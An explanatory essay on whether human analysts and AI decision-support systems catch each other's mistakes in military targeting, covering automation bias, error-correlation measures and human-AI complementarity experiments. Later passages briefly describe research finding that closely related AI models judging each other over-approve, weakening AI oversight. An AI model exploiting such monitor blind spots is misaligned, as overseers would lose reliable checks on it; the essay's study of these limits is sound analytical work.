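# Can people and machines catch each other's mistakes in military targeting?

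## How a targeting decision is divided between people and machines

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and which weapon or other action to use against it. Traditionally, large staffs have done this work. Analysts study images and intercepted messages, officers rank the possible targets, lawyers advise, and a commander approves the strike. Over roughly the past decade, some militaries have handed parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the software consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions but leave the decision to use force to a person.

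One reason for keeping that person is moral and legal, and another is accuracy. The argument is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each should catch some of the other's. An image-recognition program might flag a rocket launcher that an analyst six hours into a shift would scroll past, and the analyst can see at a glance when the program has mistaken a water tank for a launcher. The idea is older than the Pentagon's best-known project in this field. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) notes that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who took charge of that project in 2017, had earlier written a paper on how human and computer-based intelligence systems complement each other.

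Whether people and machines can catch each other's mistakes depends less on how often each errs than on their error profiles, the patterns of cases each tends to get wrong. Suppose a program proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, to an analyst who normally misses one wrong target in ten. If the program's mistakes are no harder for the analyst to spot than other wrong targets, about one gets through. If all ten are tractors under tarpaulins, which also look like artillery to people, most of them might get through. Error correlation is the degree to which a person and a machine are wrong on the same cases. The analyst will presumably also reject a few of the 90 correct targets. That loss counts too, because the standard is complementarity, which means that the person and machine together do better than the better of the two alone.

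In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a U.S. National Academies committee judges that a team of people and AI will outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. The committee acknowledges that people generally assume such teams will do better.

### One strike, from sensor data to damage assessment

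The US armed forces' targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the handling of a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, illustrates what happens within these steps. It follows an invented army as it watches a town across the border. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, and almost everything that can go wrong in it does, so it is useful for seeing where errors enter but not for estimating how often they do.

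The army's software pulls together satellite images, phone records, social-media posts and footage from hacked street cameras. People decide what to collect and where to point the sensors. Some mistakes enter at this stage, through a faulty sensor or a mislabelled record. For example, when a phone of interest turns up, the system looks up its registration and finds that it is registered to Christo, a 30-year-old man. From then on the file is about Christo, even though the register doesn't show who is carrying the phone today.

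The next step is detection, in which an algorithm compares satellite images and marks changes. In one month it marks twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Analysts decide which sites to examine more closely. A wrong target (a false positive) is a person or object that someone proposes or strikes as a lawful target although it is not one. The community centre is a wrong target if the trucks are delivering food. A missed target (a false negative) is a real threat or lawful target that someone overlooks or rejects, such as a rocket workshop two streets away with no unusual traffic.

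Reviewers can object to a wrong target because it appears on their screen, but they can catch a missed target only if somebody still looks through the images that the software passed over. An analyst makes an omission error if they assume a street is clear because the software raised no alert, and so miss a workshop that it should have flagged.

Most of the other steps depend on identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define positive identification as identification based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics, by eye or through electronic signatures. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides a related process, combat identification, into three levels: whether something is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of thing it is, and, when possible, its intent. In Airwars' story, a drone's recognition software identifies the type, labelling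 some objects as "large boxes or crates" and some people, based on their size and gait, as military-aged males. The analyst, not the software, infers that the boxes hold weapons, and that inference could be wrong even if every label is right.

By then the analyst has decided about Christo. Christo's phone sent a text message that software translated as "launching soon", which triggered an emergency procedure. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. A scoring program rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force and classifies anyone who scores 7 or higher as a member. Christo scores 7. Because the threat seems imminent, the analyst has only three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it, and confirms the classification.

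The three-minute limit is based on the translation, so if the translation was wrong, it also left less time to discover the error. The evidence behind the score is less varied than it looks, because the analyst also reads Christo's social-media posts through machine translation. The posts cannot confirm the text message as a human translator could.

If Christo is a civilian, the analyst has made a commission error, which means following a machine's wrong advice. Commission and omission errors are the two forms of automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. For example, an officer who saw the software mistake a tractor for a launcher last week dismisses a correct alert today and goes with a worse guess.

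The analyst needs to know when the software is likely to be right. Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence, or the trust someone places in it, matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated program that reports 90 per cent confidence is correct nine times in ten. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence. The danger is greatest with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on. Their example is a tank-finder trained on European or winter scenes that now has to work in a desert.

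People can notice this kind of failure, which is consistent with the claim. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. But they noticed a trend during development, which is easier than spotting a single bad label in front of them.

Staff next match targets to the commander's objectives and rank them, and software may do much of the sorting. The commander can approve, change or refuse the list. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that a system that sets priorities influences which potential targets its user sees. They add that some targeting decisions move back to the design stage. The cut-off at seven is one such decision. Lowering it to six would make the program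 flag more fighters and more civilians, and raising it to eight would make it flag fewer of both. The analyst who receives a case already marked as an enemy had no part in choosing the cut-off.

Someone must then check whether the attack is lawful. In this step, which US doctrine calls validation, staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a military lawyer advises them. Whether the attack is lawful depends on three principles.

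- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians, unless and for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions in attack oblige those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to call the strike off if the facts turn out otherwise.

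Software can help by mapping nearby buildings or estimating collateral damage for each weapon. But the lawyer works largely from the file. If the file wrongly lists four men loading a truck as fighters, the error makes them look like lawful targets and also removes them from the civilian harm that the commander weighs against the military advantage.

Software can also correct people at this step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, in several copies that stop matching. Suppose new information moves a building onto the no-strike list, the register of things that forces must not attack. A planner with last week's copy may still send aircraft to it. One shared, current database would catch that mistake even if the planner was tired.

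Allies disagree about how to treat the doubt that remains. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, staff are to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. So if an analyst's assessment of a community centre differs from a program's, the outcome may depend on which doctrine applies.

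A commander or someone with delegated authority gives approval, and the steps that follow can be largely automatic. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a base in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. In the Maven Smart System, the decision-support system that grew out of such exercises, a person still gives approval before the software passes on the fire order. As a last check, US doctrine has crews continue combat identification throughout the engagement.

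The amount of checking depends on how much time and how many staff are available. Planners of American air strikes work on a cycle of about 72 hours, but a fleeting target may leave them only minutes. When a single aircraft can find, identify and attack a target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Staffs are also shrinking. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had the support of more than 2,000 staff. Probasco also reports that army leaders hope to make a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people worked at that rate and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

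Suppose the strike on the trucks goes ahead. Analysts, increasingly with software, compare images from before and after, judge how effective it was, and may recommend another. Effectiveness is a poor test of whether the target was right, because a burned truck looks much the same whether it carried flour or rockets. Unless someone on the ground reports otherwise, the assessment records a success. These reports are used to draw up the next target lists, so Christo now appears in the files as a contact of a man listed as a dead fighter.

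### Support, autonomy and control

The systems described so far are decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

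The border is less firm than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target independently. A human is in the loop when he or she must approve each action, as in manual mode, and on the loop when the machine can act alone while a person supervises and can intervene. An operator who is distracted and does nothing delays the shot when in the loop but lets it go ahead when on the loop.

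A person can be in the loop and contribute very little. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can reduce the operator to passively approving recommendations, so that a decision-support system in effect works as an autonomous weapon. This risk has led to demands for meaningful human control, which requires that a person has the information, time and authority to shape a decision rather than just formally approve it. The National Academies cite five conditions from the researchers Boardman and Butcher: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. Airwars' analyst is free to reject the score but has three minutes, cannot read the original message and cannot tell when the translation fails, so most of these conditions are unmet.

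### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether real staffs do better than the fictional one is an empirical question, and very different kinds of evidence bear on it. A theoretical model can be used to prove that two fallible judges will together outperform the better of the two if their errors differ enough, but not to determine whether a given analyst's errors differ enough from a given classifier's.

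Researchers need experiments to establish whether software advice affects the mistakes people make. They give the advice to some participants and withhold it from others. If they assign participants at random, they can attribute any difference in mistakes to the advice, unless it arose by chance. The participants are often civilians or cadets, and nobody dies when they make a mistake, so the size of an effect may be different in a wartime headquarters.

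Accident investigators have access to the real system and crew, and often the logs, so they can reconstruct how a failure happened, including who saw what and why nobody stopped it. They can say much less about how common such failures are, because they seldom investigate errors that a crew catches in time.

War reporting gives the closest view of everyday practice, such as how long a reviewer spent on each name or what commanders told reviewers to check. But reporters depend on sources with their own motives. Armed forces also rarely publish how many of the software's proposals people rejected and how many of those rejections were right, which are the figures that would help most.

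## Why people and machines make different mistakes, and when that helps

To make software that marks rocket launchers in satellite images, people label thousands of images, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The software contains no written definition of a launcher. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that anyone who understands this procedure will expect the odd errors that surprise users, and will expect them to differ from human errors.

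### How a learned model goes wrong

Stadelmann and colleagues begin with a toy example. They draw the curve y = x², pick eleven points on or near it, and fit a new curve through those points. Where the points are close together, the new curve nearly matches the true one, though a small measurement error bends it slightly. Between two points that are far apart, there is no data to guide the fit, and a flexible function such as a deep neural network could swing wildly. The fitted curve still has a value everywhere in that gap, and nothing about those values shows that they are less reliable than the rest.

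An image classifier is a curve of this kind with thousands of inputs instead of one. Suppose an enemy buys a new make of lorry after the engineers have finished collecting training images. The classifier will still give the lorry the label that is most probable given the training data, perhaps "launcher, 93 per cent". The percentage comes from the same fitted function as the label, so it can be wrong for the same reason. Engineers measure accuracy on labelled images held back from training, which is a poor guide to how the classifier will handle a lorry that appears in neither set.

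The model's output is therefore the most plausible answer given past examples, and it may contradict the input. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was given a question stating that a surgeon was a boy's father. Asked who the surgeon was to the boy, the model answered, "his mother." A similar riddle about people's assumptions, in which "his mother" is correct, is common on the web, and the model reproduced that familiar answer despite what the question said.

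They also write that a model gives any result with "optimistic confidence" and no sign that it might be wrong. This is true of many products but not of all models, because engineers can estimate uncertainty, for instance by comparing several models or calibrating confidence scores. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge that these methods take computing power and expertise, that many existing systems lack them, and that a model that has them can still be wrong while reporting high confidence.

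The training labels can be wrong too. If the analysts who labelled the images tended to call any long vehicle near a barracks a launcher, the classifier will do the same. This is probably the machine error that an analyst from the same service is least likely to notice, because they would have made it themselves.

Most models also stop learning once they go into use. Stadelmann and colleagues describe two hypothetical consequences. In the first, a program ranks possible targets using patterns from earlier conflicts and gives one site a high score because it closely resembles places that hostile forces used. But the site has become part of a civilian supply operation since the engineers collected the training data. The program has matched the pattern correctly, but the pattern no longer indicates hostile use at this site. An operator who knows about recent changes in the area looks at the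 site again.

In the second case, software that looks for anomalies misses a target, whereas the first failure produced a wrong one. The software flags sharp departures from what is normal, but the movements or radio traffic in an area shift a little at a time over several months. No single day stands out enough to trigger an alert, though the trend might well worry an experienced analyst.

ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee a minimum time for human decisions, gives a real example of outdated or unsuitable training data. Citing a podcast interview with Katrina Manson, a journalist who has covered Project Maven, ARI reports that Maven's image-recognition software initially had representative data only from places such as Afghanistan. The software was of little use when staff tried to follow refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion,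 and developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine.

A program that is accurate on single images can also be unreliable on a task that needs many of them. Stadelmann and colleagues take an industrial inspection program that is right on 95 per cent of images and give it an item so large that inspecting it takes 30 images. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. The same would hold for a staff that uses 30 images to check a stretch of road. If the road is empty, every error is a false alarm that somebody has to examine.

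This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one image doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. But an unusual road surface, for example, could cause the classifier to be wrong on all 30 images of one road and on none of the next 30. If errors always came in complete sets like this, the chance of the classifier being wrong about a given road would be 5 per cent, the same as for a single image. The true chance is presumably somewhere between this and the calculated figure, but accuracy on single images isn't enough to determine where.

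### How people go wrong

People and classifiers can both fail to recognise a vehicle, but many human errors depend less on what is in the picture than on the state of the person looking at it. An analyst may spot a vehicle under a net at nine in the morning and miss the same vehicle at three the next morning. A fixed classifier normally gives the same output both times. This difference should help each catch the other's mistakes, because there is no reason for an analyst's lapses of attention to fall on the images that the classifier gets wrong.

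Stadelmann and colleagues cite decades of research showing that heavy workloads and time pressure weaken attention and change how operators notice and interpret automated cues. People also struggle to search large volumes of mixed data, which software can do well. When several people share the work, each may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part.

Errors caused by expectation are less random. Experts tend to anchor on the first figure or description they receive, are often overconfident, and judge similar cases inconsistently. An analyst whose briefing describes a building as a headquarters is likely to assume the cars outside are staff cars. If the software produced the briefing, or the same intelligence file shaped both the briefing and the software's score, the machine's error will match what the analyst expects to see.

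Software can also change how people make mistakes. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton argues that automation introduces new types of mistake as well as removing old ones. Atherton quotes the engineering psychologist John Hawley, who studied the Patriot missile system for the US Army and concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring a system and stepping in when it fails. So an analyst's error rate when searching images may differ from their error rate when watching a machine search, which is the rate that matters if the analyst is the reviewer.

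### Measuring whether errors coincide

People and machines make mistakes for different reasons, so their mistakes are likely to differ, but we have to measure them to know by how much. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced the standard measure in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to test whether neural networks recognise objects the way people do. They reasoned that two judges who use the same strategy should be wrong on the same images, not just equally often.

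Suppose two judges each label 100 images and each gets 90 right. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on about 81 images and both wrong on about one, so they will agree in this sense on 82. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares the actual agreement with that baseline:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means the judges are right and wrong on exactly the same images. If the two judges agree on 88 images, κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. In that case, four of each judge's ten errors are shared by both.

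Geirhos and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. There were four sets of images: ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On the last set, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. For CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

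This is about as strong as the evidence for the military claim gets. A second human reviewer shares a fair number of the first one's mistakes, while on these images a network shared hardly any of a person's mistakes beyond chance. The same figures are evidence against using a second network to check the first. Geirhos and colleagues point out that combining several such networks may achieve less than designers hope, because the networks make such similar errors.

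These numbers have several limitations. The images were deliberately strange, and the gap between people and networks was narrowing for silhouettes. κ also depends on accuracy. With silhouettes, people were right 75 per cent of the time and the networks 54 per cent, and with that difference in accuracy κ cannot exceed about 0.56, however much their errors overlap. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) adds that earlier studies often reported κ without saying how uncertain it was. Even with 400 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. The paper's reanalysis of two well-known benchmarks still showed the general difference between people and machines, but many of the differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

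### Whether models are becoming more human, or more alike

ResNet-50 is an old network, and its errors may not be a good guide to those of newer models. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people with three families of models on distorted photographs: convolutional networks such as ResNet, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text. They sorted the distortions by how much human accuracy dropped. Vision-language models had the most consistently human-like errors on both moderately and severely distorted images. Still, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

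Of the other two families, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than transformers did when the distortion was moderate, but less like people's when it was severe. With heavy blurring or noise, their error consistency with people fell almost to zero. So a test on clear or slightly hazy images would not show how much a classifier's mistakes overlap with an analyst's in thick smoke.

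Xu and colleagues also looked at which wrong answer each judge gave. A moderate distortion sometimes hid the real object and suggested a particular other one, so several people gave the same wrong answer. Some of these distortions misled the models in the same way. Such shared mistakes are the ones to worry about in targeting, because two judges who independently give the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other. A tractor under a tarpaulin is a likely cause of such a mistake.

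Other recent work doesn't settle whether models' mistakes are becoming more like people's. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), networks became worse models of human vision over the past decade even as their accuracy rose on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. That finding is about which parts of an image a network relies on, and a network could rely on different parts than people do and still make similar mistakes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covers ten years of models that describe scenes. Only one type of error remained significant in the newest models, and it suggests that they sometimes use different regions of an image than people do. Some researchers have found more human-like errors in generative models, which learn to produce images as well as label them. But *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that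 the models in those comparisons also differed in size, design and training data, so the cause is unclear.

Making a program's errors more human-like may not improve it. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that fails as people do is more predictable and easier to interpret, and operators do need to predict what their software will do. But a program that failed exactly as a good analyst does could not catch that analyst's mistakes. Operators might do better with a program that makes different mistakes from theirs, and that they have used long enough to know where it goes wrong.

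The evidence that models are becoming more alike is stronger, at least for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. It found more overlap between accurate models and between models with the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend probably isn't explained just by capable models making their remaining mistakes on hard questions.

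Different AI models can make very similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If three equally good forecasters have errors that correlate this strongly, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent. At a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, averaging would reduce it by more than half. This comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research that used different questions.

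When a targeting staff uses one language model to check another, the second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both learned from much the same text. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper about markets for expert advice, cites evidence that a model judging another model's work approves too much of it when the two are closely related. The paper also assumes that progress removes errors peculiar to one system faster than errors common to all of them. If that is right, newer systems will make fewer mistakes, but a second system will miss a larger share of those that remain.

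### How much a second check is worth

The effect of shared errors can be calculated. Let p_m be the machine's error rate, p_h the person's error rate, and ρ (rho) the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = p_m·p_h + ρ·√(p_m(1 − p_m)·p_h(1 − p_h))

The first term is the joint error rate that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap, which follows from the definition of correlation. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, a judge with error rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is the joint error rate minus p_m·p_h, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. When the two error rates are equal, ρ equals κ.

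In an invented example, the machine is wrong on 10 per cent of objects and the person on 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent, or 20 objects in 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the second term also counts. Its square root is 0.12, so the joint error rate is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 5.6 per cent, or 56 objects in 1,000. Almost three times as many mistakes get past both of them, even though each is as accurate as before.

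The machine is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 objects. A reviewer whose errors are independent of the machine's catches 80 of those mistakes and misses 20. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.3, a reviewer with the same overall accuracy catches 44 and misses 56. That reviewer is right on four out of five objects overall, but on less than half of those the machine gets wrong, which are the ones the staff needs a reviewer for.

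With these error rates, ρ can range from about −0.17, where the person and the machine are never wrong together, to 0.67, where the person repeats all the machine's mistakes and adds 100 more. A value of 0.3 is not especially pessimistic. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis before they saw the software's answer. Those counts imply correlations from about 0.01 to 0.37.

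Two of the seven studies used real diagnostic software, and their results lie near opposite ends of that range. When specialists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, they and the software were both wrong in 14 of 288 judgements. That is almost exactly what independent errors would produce, though the sample is small. When 21 specialists assessed video clips of growths in the bowel, they and the software were both wrong in 1,371 of about 10,600 judgements, roughly twice the 660 or so that independent errors would produce. Most likely, some clips were hard for both, since the doctors had not yet seen the software's answers and so can't have been deferring to it.

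None of these studies includes a comparable figure for trained image analysts working with military software. The medical range shows that ρ can differ widely between tasks that sound similar, so a staff would have to measure it for its own analysts, software and type of target.

### What makes both wrong at once

Hard images can lead people and programs to make the same mistake, and so can shared data. In the case of the site that had become civilian, the operator could correct the program because they had newer information. Suppose instead that the operator checks the site in the same database that supplies the program's inputs, and the entry is two years old. The operator reasons about causes and context while the program matches patterns, but that difference doesn't help here. Both conclude that the site is military because neither has the newer information.

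A few out-of-date records can roughly double the number of objects that the person and the machine both get wrong. With error rates of 10 and 20 per cent and independent errors, both would be wrong on about 20 of 1,000 objects. If the records for 30 of those objects are out of date in a way that misleads both every time, and their other errors are still independent, that number rises to about 42. Testing the machine or the person alone would not reveal the change, because neither error rate has moved.

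Giving the two judges partly different data may not be enough either. In one experiment in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), eight models predicted house prices in California, each with a different input variable missing. Several still made strongly correlated errors. Predicting house prices is very different from targeting, but the same problem probably applies. An analyst who has one extra source but otherwise reads the same file as the software may still be wrong about the same cases. A recent photograph or a phone call to someone in the town would be more useful than rereading the file.

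Deference has the same effect as shared data, and Klein and colleagues show how to calculate it. They imagine a judge who copies another judge's answer with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If both judges are equally accurate, κ equals the probability of copying, so a second judge who copied 30 per cent of the answers would produce a κ of 0.3.

When the machine is more accurate than the person, copying its answers lowers the person's error rate but also means they catch fewer of the machine's errors. Suppose the reviewer from the example copies the machine's answer on 30 per cent of objects. Their error rate falls from 20 to 17 per cent. But in every 1,000 objects, they now catch 56 of the machine's 100 errors instead of 80, so the number of objects on which both are wrong rises from 20 to 44. A manager who measured only the reviewer's accuracy would see an improvement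 and miss the rise in shared errors.

An enemy can also cause mistakes. ARI warns that opponents will try to corrupt training data or alter what sensors see so that a classifier fails, and argues that people can recognise some attacks that software can't, which is a good reason to keep a person involved. But armies deceived human observers long before they deceived software, and an enemy who understands both will look for deceptions that work on both. The formula describes cases that nobody designed to deceive, so the error correlation a staff measures in peacetime could be too low for a war.

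### What a veto costs

So far "wrong" has meant both accepting a harmless object as a target and missing a valid one. These errors need separate treatment because a rule that reduces one usually increases the other. When software proposes targets and a person must approve them, an object goes forward only if both accept it. Suppose the machine would accept 10 per cent of 1,000 harmless objects and miss 10 per cent of 1,000 valid targets, and that both rates are 20 per cent for the person.

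| Rule | Wrong targets accepted, per 1,000 harmless objects | Valid targets lost, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine alone | 100 | 100 |
| Person alone | 200 | 200 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 20 | 280 |
| Both must agree, ρ = 0.3 | 56 | 244 |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 280 | 20 |
| Either is enough, ρ = 0.3 | 244 | 56 |

If both must agree, a valid target is approved only when the machine finds it and the person accepts it. If their errors are independent, that happens for 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of valid targets, and the other 28 per cent are missed. But the pair approves four fifths fewer wrong targets than the machine alone. Many people would accept that trade if hitting a wrong target would kill civilians, but they might not if the valid targets are missiles about to hit a city.

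With equal numbers of harmless objects and valid targets, adding the columns gives 200 mistakes for the machine alone and 300 for every rule that combines it with a person. Correlation changes how many of those mistakes are wrong targets and how many are missed targets, but not the total. So if every mistake counts the same, none of these combinations achieves complementarity. The case for the veto is that wrong targets are worse than missed ones, or that harmless objects are much more common than valid targets.

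In war, harmless objects usually outnumber valid targets. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring mutual agreement tends to work well when the thing being sought is rare, because most of the possible mistakes are then false alarms. Suppose an area contains 10,000 harmless objects and 100 valid targets. The machine alone would accept 1,000 harmless objects and miss 10 targets. If a person can veto the machine's choices, and the two make independent errors, they would accept only 200 harmless objects but miss 28 targets. That is a great improvement, but 200 of the 272 approved objects are still harmless.

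Friendly aircraft can vastly outnumber enemy missiles. Brookings cites a US Defense Science Board finding that in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks they might have been expected to counter, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly objects to one enemy object. If a system had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real attacks. A reviewer who let through one false alarm in five would still have approved about eight of them.

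The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many targets a staff attacks. Suppose a staff without software strikes 50 targets a week and 10 per cent are wrong, so five strikes are wrong. With software it strikes 500 a week and 4 per cent are wrong. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of wrong strikes has risen to 20. A commander could reply that the extra strikes may end the war sooner, or that a fixed list of 50 would now contain only two wrong targets. Both replies may be right, but they depend on what the armed force does with its new capacity, which an error rate doesn't measure.

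Volume can also affect the error rate itself. If the number of proposals grows tenfold but the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have a tenth of the time for each proposal. Time pressure makes people less attentive and more inclined to defer, so p_h and ρ would probably both rise.

### Knowing which of the two is wrong

If an analyst and a classifier disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The usual argument that people and machines can correct each other because they make different errors leaves out how to tell which one is wrong.

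In the example with independent errors, the machine and the person disagree on 260 of 1,000 objects. The machine is right on 180 of those and the person on 80. If the pair always uses the person's answer, it makes 200 mistakes, the same as the person alone. If it always uses the machine's answer, it makes 100, and the person's answers have no effect. Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives about 150 mistakes. To do better than the machine alone, the pair must settle more than 180 of the 260 disagreements (69 per cent) correctly.

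Shared errors make this harder. At ρ = 0.3, the person and the machine disagree on only 188 objects, and the machine is right on 144 of them, so the pair now has to settle 77 per cent of disagreements correctly to beat the machine. Even a perfect referee would leave 56 mistakes, because on those objects the two agree on the wrong answer and nobody has a reason to look again.

Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the final decision always follows the two judges when they agree. The pair then differs from the machine only where the person overrides it. Each correct override gains one case and each mistaken override loses one, so the pair beats the machine only if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the person only if the machine is right more often than not in the cases where the final decision follows it against the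 person's first judgement. The pair must meet both conditions to beat both judges. Neither measures how different the judges' errors are, because different errors create opportunities for correction but don't ensure that anyone takes them.

The machine's overall accuracy is of little help in deciding whose judgment to follow, so the reviewer needs some clue about the individual case. Campagner and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a rule based only on the two judges' average accuracy generally can't make the pair outperform both of them. That makes sense, because such a rule favours the same judge every time.

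The difference between human and machine errors helps most directly when the machine's error looks absurd to a person. If a program labels a water tank as a launcher, an analyst who has the image in front of them can spot the mistake. This works only if the reviewer can see what the program has misread. If the screen shows only a name and a score of 8 out of 10, an absurd error looks the same as a well-founded result.

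Another clue is information that the machine lacks, such as the operator's knowledge that the site has changed hands. A third is the ability to tell when one's own judgement is reliable, which Campagner and colleagues link to successful overrides. An analyst who is equally sure of everything will override the machine as readily on a blurred night image as on a clear one.

Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that human oversight can do harm when workload or the organisation pushes operators to approve quickly. They want people and software to train together so that operators learn where each is reliable, though they admit that nobody has yet established how well such training works. In their case of slow drift, the analyst would also have to report the problem unprompted, because there is no alert to override.

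## Civilian experiments on combining human and machine judgement

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses came in decision tasks, which are the kind a targeting staff does. Combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content, such as writing.

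Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and much of the AI in them was weak by current standards. Two studies from 2026 made the same comparison with newer language models and harder questions.

### Choosing whose answer to use

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied distorted photographs, collected 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Some questions require expert-level science or logic, some a fact from the web, and some close reading of a long story. Others require judging from a transcript whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. They also recruited 420 online workers who had experience of checking facts but no particular expertise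 in the subjects. Three to five workers answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

The researchers combined the two by routing, in which a rule decides for each question whether to use the model's answer or the people's. Their simplest rule keeps the model's answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise takes the people's. A stricter rule also requires the people to be confident, and another uses the people's answer only if they are more confident than the model. The team dropped one test set because the model got 98.3 per cent of it right, tuned the thresholds on 40 per cent of the remaining questions, and tested the rules on the other 952.

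The people scored 49.9 per cent, the model 68.9 per cent and the best combination 69.3 per cent. The combination's gain of 0.4 points over the model is about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to rule out chance.

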